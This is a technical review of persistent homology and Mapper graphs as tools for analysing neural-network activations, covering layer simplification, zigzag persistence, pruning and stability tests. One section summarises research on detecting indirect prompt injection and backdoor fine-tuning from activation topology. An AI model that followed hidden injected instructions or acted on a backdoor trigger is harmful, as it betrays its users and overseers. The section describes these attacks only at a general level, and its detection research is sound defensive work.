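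Researchers can give Ripser these distances instead of straight-line distances. In the fifty-dimensional tests, spectral distances did best on most of the shapes, including a circle, two linked circles and a sphere. The exception was a doughnut surface, where effective resistance only matched straight-line distance and diffusion distance did badly until the surface had more sample points. Spectral distances also scored higher than the alternatives on six sets of gene-activity measurements with known cycles.

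This is good evidence that the method can recover a known loop, but finding unknown loops in activations is harder. Damrich and colleagues report the best settings for each distance on each data set, which they could identify only because they knew the right number of loops. They found some long-lived loops in the gene data that were probably wrong, and they have no proof that spectral distances overcome the problem. They suggest applying the method to neural networks but don't test it there. Their noise is also equally strong in every direction, whereas activations vary in structured ways unrelated to a given loop, for example with the background of a photograph.

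### Zigzag persistence across layers

A separate diagram for each layer can't show whether a loop in one layer continues into the next. Ordinary persistent homology can't link the layers either. It requires each complex to contain the one before it, but edges both appear and disappear between layers as some points move closer together and others move apart.

Zigzag persistence allows the sequence to go in both directions. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, place the intersection of each pair of neighbouring layers between them:

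K₁ ← K₁ ∩ K₂ → K₂ ← K₂ ∩ K₃ → K₃ …

Here Kₗ is the complex for layer l, and the intersection contains the simplices that both layers share. Each arrow goes from a complex to one that contains it. Carlsson and de Silva proved that the homology of such a sequence breaks up into bars in a unique way. A bar now covers a range of layers instead of distances. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) uses the same construction for a transformer that makes predictions from data tables. The transformer's 12 layers and the 11 intersections between them give 23 positions in the sequence.

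Suppose four inputs form a loop a–b–c–d–a in one layer and a loop a–c–b–d–a in the next. Both layers have one loop, so comparing Betti numbers shows no change. The layers share only the edges b–c and a–d, which don't form a loop, so zigzag persistence gives two separate bars. If the second layer had kept the original four edges, it would give a single bar covering both layers.

Gardinazzi and colleagues build each layer's complex by joining every prompt to its k nearest neighbours and filling in any group whose members are all joined to one another. Doubling every activation leaves these neighbours unchanged, which avoids the false splits that a fixed clustering radius can create. But the method doesn't vary the scale within a layer, so the results depend on k. They tried values of k from 1 to 15 and chose 4 because it gave the most holes.

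Researchers can also link the layers with unions instead of intersections, because a union contains both of its neighbouring layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, point out that some features depend on which link the researcher chooses.

Bar length also has a different meaning in a zigzag diagram. Many short bars indicate that the inputs' neighbours are changing quickly from layer to layer, whereas a short bar in an ordinary diagram is often noise. Long bars indicate that some of the inputs' arrangement is stable. The loop behind a long bar can still gain and lose inputs between layers, so a researcher would have to list its members at each layer to describe what it represents.

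## What persistent homology has found across layers

The best-known claim in this area is that a classifier simplifies its data layer by layer, until each class is a single piece without holes. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) bases this claim on more than 10,000 experiments with artificial and real data.

### Known shapes and falling Betti numbers

Naitzat and colleagues knew the correct Betti numbers of their artificial data before it entered the network. Each task had two classes in regions that didn't overlap. In one example, the first class filled five disks inside a square and the second filled the rest of the square, so the first class started with five pieces and no loops, and the second with one piece and five loops. They studied networks with perfect accuracy on the training data and an error of about 0.01 per cent on new data, and estimated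 the Betti numbers of each class separately at every layer.

The network for the five disks had three units per layer. From layer 2 to layer 8, the disk class had 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 pieces. Across the experiments, both classes nearly always ended as one piece with no holes.

A single Betti number can rise across the layers, as in one of their illustrations, where a class shaped like a figure eight breaks into two pieces while losing its loops. They therefore define topological complexity as the sum of all the Betti numbers, which doesn't rise in that illustration.

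Most of the reduction happened in the later layers, while the early layers mainly bent and stretched the data. In shallower networks, most of the simplification still happened in the last few layers. Retraining the same architecture on the same data gave a similar pattern across layers.

The final result is not very surprising, because training pushes the outputs for each class towards the same value. A network with almost no errors should therefore gather each class into one clump. A classifier doesn't need such clumps, since a flat boundary can separate a ring from a ball while leaving the ring intact. Where in the network the simplification happens is more informative.

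### ReLU against tanh

Naitzat and colleagues also found that the Betti numbers fell faster in networks that use ReLU than in networks that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, while tanh smoothly maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

ReLU can merge separate pieces of a class by folding. Suppose one class has a clump of inputs near −1 and another near 1, and the second class lies near 0. Two ReLU units compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and a unit in the next layer adds them. The sum is near 1 for both clumps of the first class, so they become one piece, and it is near 0 for the second class.

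Tanh gives different numbers different values, and both it and its inverse are continuous. It is therefore a homeomorphism onto its image and can't change Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues conclude that a tanh network can't simplify topology in exact arithmetic, and that it does so in practice because computers round values very close to 1 or −1.

The difference in speed is useful to know, but this explanation is incomplete because it covers only tanh itself and not the weights between the layers, which can also merge points. For example, a network can have two units, h₁ = tanh(2x + 1) and h₂ = tanh(2x − 1), followed by a unit that computes h₁ − h₂. Inputs of −1 and 1 both give 0.23, and an input of 0 gives 1.52, so this network merges the two clumps without any rounding.

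Rounding also requires large inputs. By their formula, tanh rounds to 1 in double precision only for inputs above about 19. In the low-precision format they discuss, the threshold is about 3.5, so rounding is a more plausible cause there.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero, so it is a homeomorphism, like tanh. Yet it also simplified the data faster than tanh did, so whether the function is invertible can't be the whole explanation.

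A simpler possibility is that the estimated Betti numbers fell before the true ones did. At a fixed scale, two pieces count as one once the gap between them is small enough. A tanh layer can narrow the gap relative to the spacing of the points without closing it.

### Complexity that doesn't fall

In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) found instead that topological complexity in fully connected networks didn't decrease with each layer and often increased during training.

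They summarised each layer's persistence diagram as a persistence landscape. A bar with birth b and death d becomes a tent-shaped function of the scale t,

max(0, min(t − b, d − t)),

and the landscape records the highest tent at each scale, the second highest, and so on. The size of the landscape then serves as the measure of complexity. If size means total area, each bar contributes (d − b)²/4, so long bars count far more than short ones.

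The number of holes can fall from one layer to the next while the total area under the persistence landscape grows. Suppose a layer has two loops, both with birth 1 and death 2, and the next layer has one loop with birth 1 and death 3. At scale 1.5, the number of loops falls from two to one, but the total area rises from 0.5 to 1.

The choice of scale could also account for the difference between the two studies. Naitzat and colleagues computed a full barcode only for the input data, and used it to choose a scale for every layer. They measured distances along a graph that links near neighbours, so stretching the data uniformly doesn't change their counts. It does change a landscape built from straight-line distances. If a layer doubles every activation and the result isn't rescaled, the area under the landscape quadruples.

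The data also matter. The artificial shapes had few dimensions and dense samples, so the true holes were easy to recognise. Sparse samples in many dimensions produce many short-lived loops, and a landscape includes all of them. If two classes share a diagram, the gap between them lengthens a bar in dimension 0 as the network pulls them apart. The landscape would therefore grow even while the Betti numbers of each class fall.

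The two results are therefore compatible. The evidence supports a limited version of the simplification claim, in which the number of prominent holes in each class falls with depth in small, very accurate classifiers. It doesn't establish that every layer makes activations simpler in general. Naitzat and colleagues considered a full analysis of standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely out of reach with the technology of the time. Computing both summaries from the same activations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of summary.

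Later work has shown that new topological features can appear even when the total count falls or stays constant. In Paluzo-Hidalgo's small network, for example, a new loop replaced one that had vanished.

*Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep ReLU networks can have decision regions (the sets of inputs assigned to one class) with exponentially more pieces than shallow ones. Guss and Salakhutdinov had conjectured this from experiments, and it supports the idea that complicated data can require depth. The advantage of depth is not specific to ReLU, since Bianchini and Scarselli had already found a similar exponential gap for smooth, tanh-like activation functions in 2014, using the sum of the Betti numbers. These theorems concern what some choice of weights can achieve, so they don't predict what training will do at each layer.

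### Distances between the layers of ResNet-18

For larger networks, researchers usually compare persistence diagrams instead of counting holes. Purvine and colleagues did this for every pair of convolutional layers in ResNet-18, averaging the sliced Wasserstein distances over ten random batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard deviation across batches was less than 17 per cent of the mean.

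The distances formed a grid-like pattern. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similarly two layers relate the same inputs to each other. They attributed that pattern to ResNet's shortcuts, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

Purvine and colleagues then applied two tests that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had proposed in 2021. The specificity test checks whether a measure ignores differences that come only from the random start of training. For this test, Purvine and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random seeds. They took layer 9 of one network, model A, and listed its distances to each layer of model A and to each layer of another network. The correlation between the two lists, averaged over the other 99 networks, was about 0.907. Repeating this for every layer of model A gave an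 average of about 0.910.

The pattern of distances is therefore highly reproducible, but it may not reflect loops or clusters. Persistence diagrams depend on the scale of the activations, and Purvine and colleagues describe no rescaling between layers. If training consistently gives each layer a typical scale, differences in scale alone could produce a stable pattern. To check this, one could replace each diagram with the mean distance between its points, tabulate the difference in means for every pair of layers, and see whether the table has the same grid and a similar correlation.

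### What failing the sensitivity test means

The sensitivity test checks whether a measure detects the loss of important information. Purvine and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer's point cloud and measured the distance between the original and reduced versions. They counted a change as detectable only if this distance exceeded the average distance between the same layer in different training runs. The results depended heavily on depth, and the measure failed the test overall, as CKA had.

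This failure is understandable because diagrams depend on distances between points, and a few directions of large variance can dominate those distances. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen points is twice the total variance, so deleting components holding 5 per cent of the variance shortens a typical distance by only about 2.5 per cent. The diagram may hardly change, even if the deleted components were the only ones that distinguished cats from dogs.

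When the sliced Wasserstein distance is used as a similarity measure, a large value is more informative than a small one. If two layers are further apart than the same layer is across two training runs, they probably differ in some real way, although perhaps only in scale. A small value is weak evidence that they contain the same information, so it would be risky to remove a layer, or to accept a compressed copy of a network, only because its diagrams look nearly unchanged.

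### Comparing layers input by input

Like McCabe's distance between Mapper graphs, diagram distances do not depend on which input is which. Suppose one layer places a near b and c near d, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 10 between the pairs. The next layer places a near c and b near d, with the same distances. The two persistence diagrams are identical, so their sliced Wasserstein distance is zero.

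Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by using the same inputs in both layers. It starts with a table of the distances between inputs in each layer and divides each table by a typical large distance to remove differences in overall scale. It then builds a third table from the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. It compares the Vietoris–Rips complex of each layer with the complex from this third table, and adds up the ranges of scale over which their pieces and loops fail to match.

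In the example, the third table has a distance of 1 for a–b, c–d, a–c and b–d, so all four inputs are connected at scale 1. Each layer on its own has two pieces until scale 10, and this difference makes RTD positive. The two layers can have different numbers of units, because RTD only needs distances within each layer.

RTD can compare how two layers arrange the same photographs but, unlike diagram distances, it can't compare two different sets of photographs. Purvine and colleagues left a thorough comparison of the two methods to future work. RTD should also be compared with a simpler method, such as counting shared nearest neighbours. That count would also detect the change in the example, where every input's nearest neighbour changes between the layers. RTD is most likely to add information when inputs keep most of their neighbours but a few changed links join two groups or close a loop.

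### Language models: zigzag persistence and pruning

Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence to track holes in the arrangement of prompts through the layers of several language models. One of their measures is the share of holes at one layer that still exist at another. If nearly all the holes still exist at a later layer, the layers in between have changed the arrangement very little by this measure.

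This leads to a pruning rule, which makes a model smaller and faster by removing the layers across which most holes persist. Gardinazzi and colleagues report results comparable to those of leading pruning methods. This is decent evidence that the descriptors identify layers the model can do without, but weaker evidence that topology is needed to find them, because a simple alternative is to remove layers whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as their inputs.

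Shared neighbours are an even closer comparison, because the complexes in this method depend only on which prompts are nearest neighbours. If no neighbours change between two layers, every hole must survive. A researcher could rank the layers by the share of neighbours they preserve and prune in that order. If the resulting models performed as well as those pruned using holes, the holes would have contributed little to the choice of layers, though they could still help describe how groups of prompts split and rejoin.

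### Signatures of adversarial inputs

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared normal and adversarial conditions in six language models. One adversarial condition was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model has to process. The other was backdoor fine-tuning, which trains a model to behave differently when a trigger is present. In both, fewer, larger and more widely spaced features replaced the many small-scale features of the normal point clouds, a change they call topological compression.

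Forty-one numbers summarised each barcode. Nineteen describe pieces, 21 describe loops and one is the ratio of loops to pieces. The same pattern appeared in six models and under two kinds of attack, so it is probably not peculiar to one architecture, but it could have a simpler cause than a change in topology.

Bars in dimension 0 can be longer because the prompts are farther apart on average or because the cloud has a higher intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a small region of it. For n points in a region of fixed width and intrinsic dimension d, the typical length of a link in the minimum spanning tree is proportional to n^(−1/d). With 1,000 points, this factor is about 0.03 for d = 2 and 0.50 for d = 10, so the bars grow much longer as the dimension rises, even if the cloud has no clusters or loops.

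A fair test would compare a classifier trained on the 41 numbers with one trained on mean distance, average vector length and an estimate of intrinsic dimension. The normal and adversarial prompts should also have similar lengths and formats. Otherwise, both classifiers could learn to recognise the format of the attack.

### Changes during alignment fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues included simpler measures in their study of helpful, harmless and mixed training. They trained four models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

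Each model was saved every five steps during the first 50 or so training steps. Subsamples of 160 points were drawn from each cloud of 250 prompts, and the speed of topological change was measured by the Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of consecutive saves.

The speed rose quickly and then fell, peaking at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training type, significantly more of the change occurred in the first third of the saves than when the order of the saves was shuffled. Further runs of TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, with three seeds each, had nearly the same peaks.

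This early burst is well supported, but detecting it doesn't require persistent homology. The same burst appeared in the cloud's total variance, its mean pairwise distance and the movement of its average vector.

In Gemma, the average vector and the variance had almost stopped changing by about step 35, but the loop diagrams kept changing faster than their baseline after that. Malhotra and colleagues conclude from this that persistent homology detects a reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

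Small independent movements of the prompts could explain this too. If 250 vectors each move the same distance in unrelated directions, their average moves only about one sixteenth as far, and their mean pairwise distance may barely change. Such movements don't cancel in the same way in the Wasserstein distance, because it combines the changes in every loop. A random Gaussian cloud of matching size and dimension had about 238 loops. If the birth or death of each one shifted by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance would be about 1.5.

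The missing baseline is the average distance each prompt's vector moves between saves, which is easy to compute because the prompts stay the same. If this distance also stayed high after step 35, the changes in the loop diagrams would probably reflect ordinary movement of the vectors. If it fell while the diagrams kept changing, the case for topology would be much stronger.

### How distinct were the training objectives?

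Malhotra and colleagues also report that the three types of training produce different topological signatures. For the most clearly separated pair of training types in Gemma, a few loop features had effect sizes of about 1 to 2, measured by Hedges' g (the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation). These effects are large, but they are the largest from 41 features and three possible pairs.

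The comparison at the end of training had only one run for each objective. The permutation test can't assess it, because swapping the labels of three single runs leaves the total separation unchanged. The test does work with three runs per objective, and the researchers applied it that way to the early part of training. The objectives were not distinguishable there, with p-values of 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral. The later differences could be real, but one run per objective isn't enough to tell whether they exceed the normal variation between runs.

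The models' starting points seemed to matter more. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the dimension-0 bars in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. But Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model in the study and differs from the others in many other ways, so its earlier tuning may not explain the difference.

The entropy values were close to those of random noise. The Gaussian cloud had an entropy of about 5.07, which is also the maximum for the 159 finite bars of a 160-point cloud (ln 159 = 5.07). A value near the maximum means that all the links in the minimum spanning tree have almost the same length, as is typical of high-dimensional noise. Malhotra and colleagues therefore put more weight on how all 41 features change together than on entropy alone.

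The diagrams changed in the base models even though refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent. The researchers measured behaviour on only 60 prompts, so this rate corresponds to one or two refusals. A more sensitive measure, the change in next-token probabilities, did detect changes in behaviour. It peaked at the same checkpoint as the change in topology in four of nine comparisons and one checkpoint later in the other five. Because the checkpoints were five steps apart, this is weak evidence that the topology changes first.

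### Clouds of prompt tokens

Jiang and colleagues used persistent homology to classify individual questions as clear or ill-posed. Ill-posed questions include those that are ambiguous or missing details. They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They summarised each question's token cloud with seven numbers, three for pieces and four for loops, and used these as input to a linear classifier.

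The main baseline, AEN, used seven individual neurons that help predict ambiguity. The researchers also asked the models directly, using several kinds of prompt. The table gives macro-F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five random splits of the data. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. AmbigQA has two classes and 2,370 test questions, and CLAMBER has nine classes and 640 test questions.

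| Model | AmbigQA, topology | AmbigQA, AEN | CLAMBER, topology | CLAMBER, AEN | CLAMBER, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 73.8 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.7 | 79.9 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3 | 75.1 | 41.0 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9 | 75.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78.4 | 68.1 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 66.5 | 37.4 | 34.1 | 45.3 |
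| Ministral-3-8B | 78.0 | 81.6 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 78.0 | 83.6 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 32.2 |

On average, topology scored 3.1 percentage points higher than AEN on AmbigQA and 2.8 points higher on CLAMBER. Most of the advantage on AmbigQA comes from the two Gemma models, and it shrinks to 0.4 points without them. The advantage on CLAMBER is more consistent, with topology scoring higher for seven of the eight models, but simply prompting the model did better than topology for three of them.

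The topology scores on AmbigQA range only from 78.0 to 79.3 across very different models, while the AEN scores range from 66.5 to 83.6. The topology scores may be so similar because all eight models represent ambiguity in the same geometric way, or because the seven numbers mostly reflect something about the text that doesn't depend on the model, such as its length.

At least one of the seven numbers, the share of total dimension-0 persistence in the five longest bars, depends directly on the number of tokens in the question. If all the bars had the same length, this share would be 5/(T − 1) for a question with T tokens, which is 0.50 for 11 tokens and 0.25 for 21. Since AmbigQA's clarified questions are probably longer than the ambiguous ones, this number could separate many pairs even if it carried no information about ambiguity.

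The plots for CLAMBER raise the same concern. The most compact group consists of questions made difficult by conflicting examples in the prompt, which probably make the prompts longer and give them a distinctive format. The first baseline to try would be a classifier given only the token count, and the second would add the mean distance between tokens and their average norm. If these came close to 79 per cent on AmbigQA, persistent homology would add little.

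Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of their numbers can separate clear from ambiguous questions, assuming that ambiguity appears in the token cloud as well-separated groups or as a large loop. The points in the cloud are the question's tokens, and there is no obvious reason why they should form these shapes when the question is ambiguous. The assumption would be plausible for a cloud of possible answers, since a question with two answers might give two groups.

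### Using topology to steer a model

Jiang and colleagues also used the seven numbers to steer two of the models towards asking for clarification or declining to answer. For each new question, their method finds topologically similar questions that the model had handled well and others that it had answered too directly. It subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first and adds the difference to the model's activations.

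They tested this on questions for which the unsteered response was unacceptable. Averaged over both models, 55.6 per cent of the steered responses on AmbigQA were acceptable, compared with 22.3 per cent for a version of AEN. On CLAMBER, the figures were 46.7 and 32.6 per cent. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the responses. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points for Qwen3.5-9B on AmbigQA.

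These are large improvements, but the two methods differ in more than topology. AEN uses the same direction for every question and changes only seven neurons, while the topological method calculates a new direction for each question and can change every neuron. One could measure how much of the improvement comes from persistent homology by replacing the similar questions with ones chosen at random, or by the distance between their average activations, and keeping everything else the same.

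## Testing whether the structure is real

A fork or loop in a Mapper graph can come from the network, the sample of inputs, the lens or the clustering radius. Researchers need to rule out the last three before they attribute the structure to the network.

### Searching until a fork appears

Tuning the settings by hand, as Purvine and colleagues did, risks confirmation bias, which Rathore and colleagues acknowledge for TopoAct. The risk is serious because there are many graphs to choose from. TopoAct's public demo has 54, covering nine layers of InceptionV1 with three overlaps and two ways of choosing the radius ε for each. If each graph independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing a convincing fork by accident, there would be a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. Graphs of the same layer share their points, so the true figure would be lower, but readers still need to know how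 many graphs someone looked at before choosing one.

Rathore and colleagues checked one of their forks, the leg–face fork in mixed4c. They drew a box around the fork's points in the original space and applied PCA to everything inside it, about 86,000 of the 300,000 activation vectors. The fork's points formed clusters that stood apart from their neighbours, and the team concluded that the fork was not spurious. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because DBSCAN had already selected those points for being close together, so they would probably stand out whether or not they formed a fork. Repeating the procedure with clusters from unbranched chains would show how often it gives the same result.

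Rathore and colleagues believe that only automatic parameter tuning can resolve confirmation bias. A simpler precaution would also reduce it a lot. A researcher can explore half of the inputs freely, write down the fork and the settings, and then build a single graph from the other half.

### A fork made by the lens and the radius

The norm lens and a fixed ε can create the fork described earlier even without a search. A simplified calculation shows where the fork appears.

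Suppose the activation vectors of two classes lie along two straight lines from the origin, with the same angle θ between the lines at every norm. Two vectors of norm r, one from each class, are 2r·sin(θ/2) apart. In an interval of norms that starts at a, the closest pair from different classes has norm a. If the points along each line are closely spaced, clustering therefore separates the classes only when

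a > ε / (2·sin(θ/2)).

For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues used ε = 8.71 with random positions. If the directions of two classes differ by θ = 60 degrees, 2·sin(θ/2) is 1, so the distance between activations of equal norm is the norm itself, and the classes separate once it exceeds 8.71. With the norm intervals [0, 5], [4, 9], [8, 13], [12, 17] and [16, 21], the first three start below 8.71 and each give one mixed cluster, while the last two start above it and each give two clusters. The Mapper graph is a chain of three nodes that splits into two arms, even though the angle between the classes is 60 degrees throughout.

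The fork moves when ε changes. Halving ε moves the branching node down to [4, 9], and doubling ε removes the fork. The angle matters too:

| Angle between the classes | Norm at which they separate (ε = 8.71) | Cosine distance at every norm |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.83 | 0.13 |
| 60° | 8.71 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 5.03 | 1.50 |

With ten classes, the same effect would produce the mixed centre and single-class arms that Purvine and colleagues found. It can also produce an apparent hierarchy. If deer and horses are 30 degrees apart and trucks are 90 degrees from both, trucks branch off at a norm of 6.16 and the two animals separate at 16.83. The network would appear to distinguish vehicles from animals first, and then one animal from another. The angles would be real information about the network, but the order of the forks would come from the formula.

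Clustering by cosine distance instead exposes this artefact. In the 60-degree example, the cosine distance between the classes is 0.5 at every norm, so any radius below 0.5 gives two separate chains, any larger radius gives one chain, and no radius gives a fork. If the classes were 10 degrees apart at a norm of 5 and 60 degrees apart at a norm of 15, their cosine distances would be 0.015 and 0.5. A radius of 0.1 would then give a fork that reflects a real change in direction.

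Noise can still mislead this test. Adding a random deviation of length 5 at right angles to a vector turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 50 by only about 6 degrees. Short vectors from different classes could therefore overlap in direction while long ones do not, even if the underlying class directions do not change with norm. A fork that remains under cosine distance shows that the classes are easier to tell apart by direction at higher norms, but it does not show the cause.

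The fixed-angle artefact can't explain the adjective fork in layer 3 of BERT, because Rathore and colleagues found it with cosine distance.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mapper's theory begins with continuous shapes, where connected pieces replace clusters and there are no sampling errors. *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) treats the Mapper graph as a pixelated version of the Reeb graph. If the lens has finitely many critical values and the level sets keep the same form between those values, every branch or hole in the Mapper graph corresponds to one in the Reeb graph. Mapper can still miss features of the continuous shape.

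Whether Mapper misses a feature depends on where the intervals fall. Suppose the lens values along a trunk run from 0 to 20, and a side arm leaves the trunk at 10 and ends at 14. The intervals are 8 long and each overlaps the next by 2. If one interval runs from 12 to 20, it contains the end of the arm but not the junction, so the arm and the trunk form separate clusters and the graph has a fork. If every interval is shifted down by 3, that interval runs from 9 to 17 and contains the junction and the whole arm. The next interval starts at 15 and contains none of the arm, so the fork disappears.

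This arm is visible only if an interval starts between 10 and 14. The intervals start 6 apart, so two thirds of the possible positions show the fork. An arm longer than 6 would always be visible. Carrière and Oudot use the same idea to measure stability. They count a feature as stable if it would take a large change to the lens or the cover to remove it.

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, extend the theory to finite samples. Their version of Mapper joins points within a distance δ of each other and uses the connected pieces of each slice as clusters. The intervals have length r and overlap by a proportion g of their length, with g below one half. The main theorem has three conditions:

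1. δ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and of its convexity radius. The reach is small where the shape bends sharply or almost touches itself.
2. The lens values of any two sample points within δ of each other differ by less than gr, the length of the overlap.
3. Every point of the shape is within δ/4 of a sample point.

If these hold, the bottleneck distance between the features of the Mapper graph and those of the Reeb graph is at most r + 2ω(δ). The persistence diagrams record the range of lens values that each branch or hole covers, and ω(δ) bounds how much the lens can change over a distance δ. When the lens is the norm, ω(δ) = δ is enough, because the norms of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them.

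The 60-degree example breaks the first condition. If the norms run from 5 to 20, the two classes form separate line segments whose closest points are 5 apart. The reach is then at most 2.5, so δ can be at most 0.625. With a radius of 8.71, Mapper joins the segments into a fork that doesn't exist in the Reeb graph.

Carrière and colleagues also use the theorem to choose the settings. They take a subsample and set δ to the largest distance from any point in the full sample to its nearest point in the subsample. They choose g between 1/3 and 1/2, and make r just large enough to satisfy the second condition. For large samples, they prove that no other method of estimating the Reeb graph can have a much lower worst-case error. They also describe confidence regions, under which a branch or loop is significant if it covers a wide enough range of lens values.

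These guarantees apply only to long branches. A branch in the Mapper graph must match a real one if it covers more than twice the error bound. With g = 0.4 and their choice of r, the bound is at least 1.8r, so the branch must cover more than 3.6r. Successive nodes are 0.6r apart, so it needs more than six nodes. In the horse–deer fork in ResNet-18, Rathore and colleagues describe two nodes on the deer branch and three on the horse branch. These branches may well be real, but they are too short for the theorem to establish that, even under ideal conditions.

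Rathore and colleagues credit Brown, Bobrowski, Munch and Wang with showing in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about sampling, two Mapper graphs are close if their points come from the same probability density. To address Mapper's instability, Dey, Mémoli and Wang built graphs over a hierarchy of covers and summarised them in one persistence diagram. That diagram is stable, but Carrière and Oudot point out that it is hard to relate to an ordinary Mapper graph. For Ball Mapper graphs whose landmarks change with the data, Manzanares and Bulauan offer a general stability principle but no unconditional theorem.

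### Do activations meet the assumptions?

Rathore and colleagues couldn't verify that activations follow an (a,b)-standard distribution. In such a distribution, a ball of radius t around any point of the shape has a probability of at least min(atᵇ, 1), so no part of the shape can be too rare. The number b is roughly the intrinsic dimension of the data.

The convergence rate supports their other doubt, that 300,000 vectors may not be enough. For a lens such as the norm, the error bound is proportional to (log n / n)^(1/b) when a and b are known. With n = 300,000, this factor is 0.006 for b = 2 but 0.37 for b = 10. Halving the error at b = 10 would take about a thousand times as many points.

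The theorem also assumes a smooth manifold, which activations may not form. ReLU turns the straight line of points (t, −t) into an L, whose corner gives it a reach of zero, so no positive δ satisfies the first condition. A cloud that forks, like the letter Y, isn't a manifold at all.

Published settings are also unlikely to satisfy the second condition. Purvine and colleagues' graphs use 40 intervals with 25 per cent overlap, so neighbouring intervals overlap by 1/121 of the range of norms. The condition requires any two vectors within a radius of 8.71 of each other to have norms that differ by less than this overlap. The radius alone guarantees this only if the norms span more than 1,050. Anyone with the activations can check the condition directly.

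A single outlier can also make the automatic method fail. For 300,000 points, the recommended subsample has fewer than 24,000, so a random subsample will leave out any particular outlier more than 90 per cent of the time. δ is then at least the outlier's distance to the subsample, and if the outlier is far enough away, δ will be large enough to join all the other points together. Carrière and colleagues themselves describe Mapper's lack of robustness to outliers as a major drawback.

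### Varying the settings, inputs and training runs

The theorems don't establish whether a fork in activations is real, so researchers have to test it empirically. They should first record which inputs are in the branching node and which are in each arm. The fork recurs in a new graph if most of the inputs from the two arms are in separate chains that meet at a node containing most of the original branching inputs. Under this definition, a different fork elsewhere in the graph doesn't count. If the new graph uses different inputs, researchers can define the groups by label and range of norms instead.

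The tests below start with the cheapest, so that a weak structure fails early.

The first test is to rebuild the graph over a grid of parameters. Three numbers of intervals, three overlaps and five values of ε make 45 graphs, which would take 11 to 23 hours at the speeds that Rathore and colleagues report for their servers. Another useful test is to shift the intervals without changing their length. Small changes to these settings could add or remove the fork even in the ten-point Y. A fork that appears only at a few isolated settings is probably an artefact. If the norm at the fork rises in proportion to ε, or the fork disappears under cosine distance, the fork is probably an effect of vector length.

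In the second test, the researcher draws many random halves of the images and builds a graph from each. Sampling with replacement, as in the standard bootstrap, is a poor choice because it duplicates points. With minPts = 5, a vector that appears five times would become a core point even with no other vectors nearby. When each image contributes several positions, the sample should keep or drop all of them together. A fork that recurs in only a small share of the halves depends on particular images.

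McCabe calls this kind of variation empirical stability and proposes measuring it with distances between Mapper graphs built from different samples of the same population. Those distances also provide a baseline for other comparisons. If the graphs before and after a change to the images differ no more than graphs built from two random halves of the original images, there is no evidence that the change had an effect.

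The third test repeats the analysis on networks trained from different random seeds. If the same groups of images rarely fork in the other networks, the structure is specific to one training run. It could still be real in that network, but it would not support a claim about the architecture or the data.

Purvine and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 Mapper graphs from a single trained network. They argue that the structures don't depend on the training run because distances between persistence diagrams were similar across 100 networks. But the forks could change while the diagrams stayed similar, because a Y and a line segment have the same homology. The Mapper and persistence experiments also used different images and different rules for choosing positions.

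### Comparing with null models

A null model keeps some properties of the data and removes others, to see whether the structure needs what was removed.

Rair and colleagues used random lenses as a baseline, which shows how much of the structure depends on the chosen lens. If the groups separate as clearly with random directions as with the norm, the norm has no special role, and the result may show only that the groups are far apart. If the fork appears only with the norm, any claim about it should mention the norm.

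Next, the researcher keeps the graph fixed and shuffles the labels among the images. If the real arms are no purer than those in most shuffled versions, the arms are unrelated to the labels. If k of m shuffles give arms at least as pure as the real ones, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). A researcher who picked the purest fork in the real graph must also pick the purest fork in each shuffled version.

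This test is easy to pass in the last layer of a classifier. With ten equally common classes, the largest class in an arm of 50 shuffled images usually makes up about 17 per cent of the arm, so an arm that is 90 per cent deer passes. The test shows that the arms match the labels, but it does not show whether they are truly joined at a branching node.

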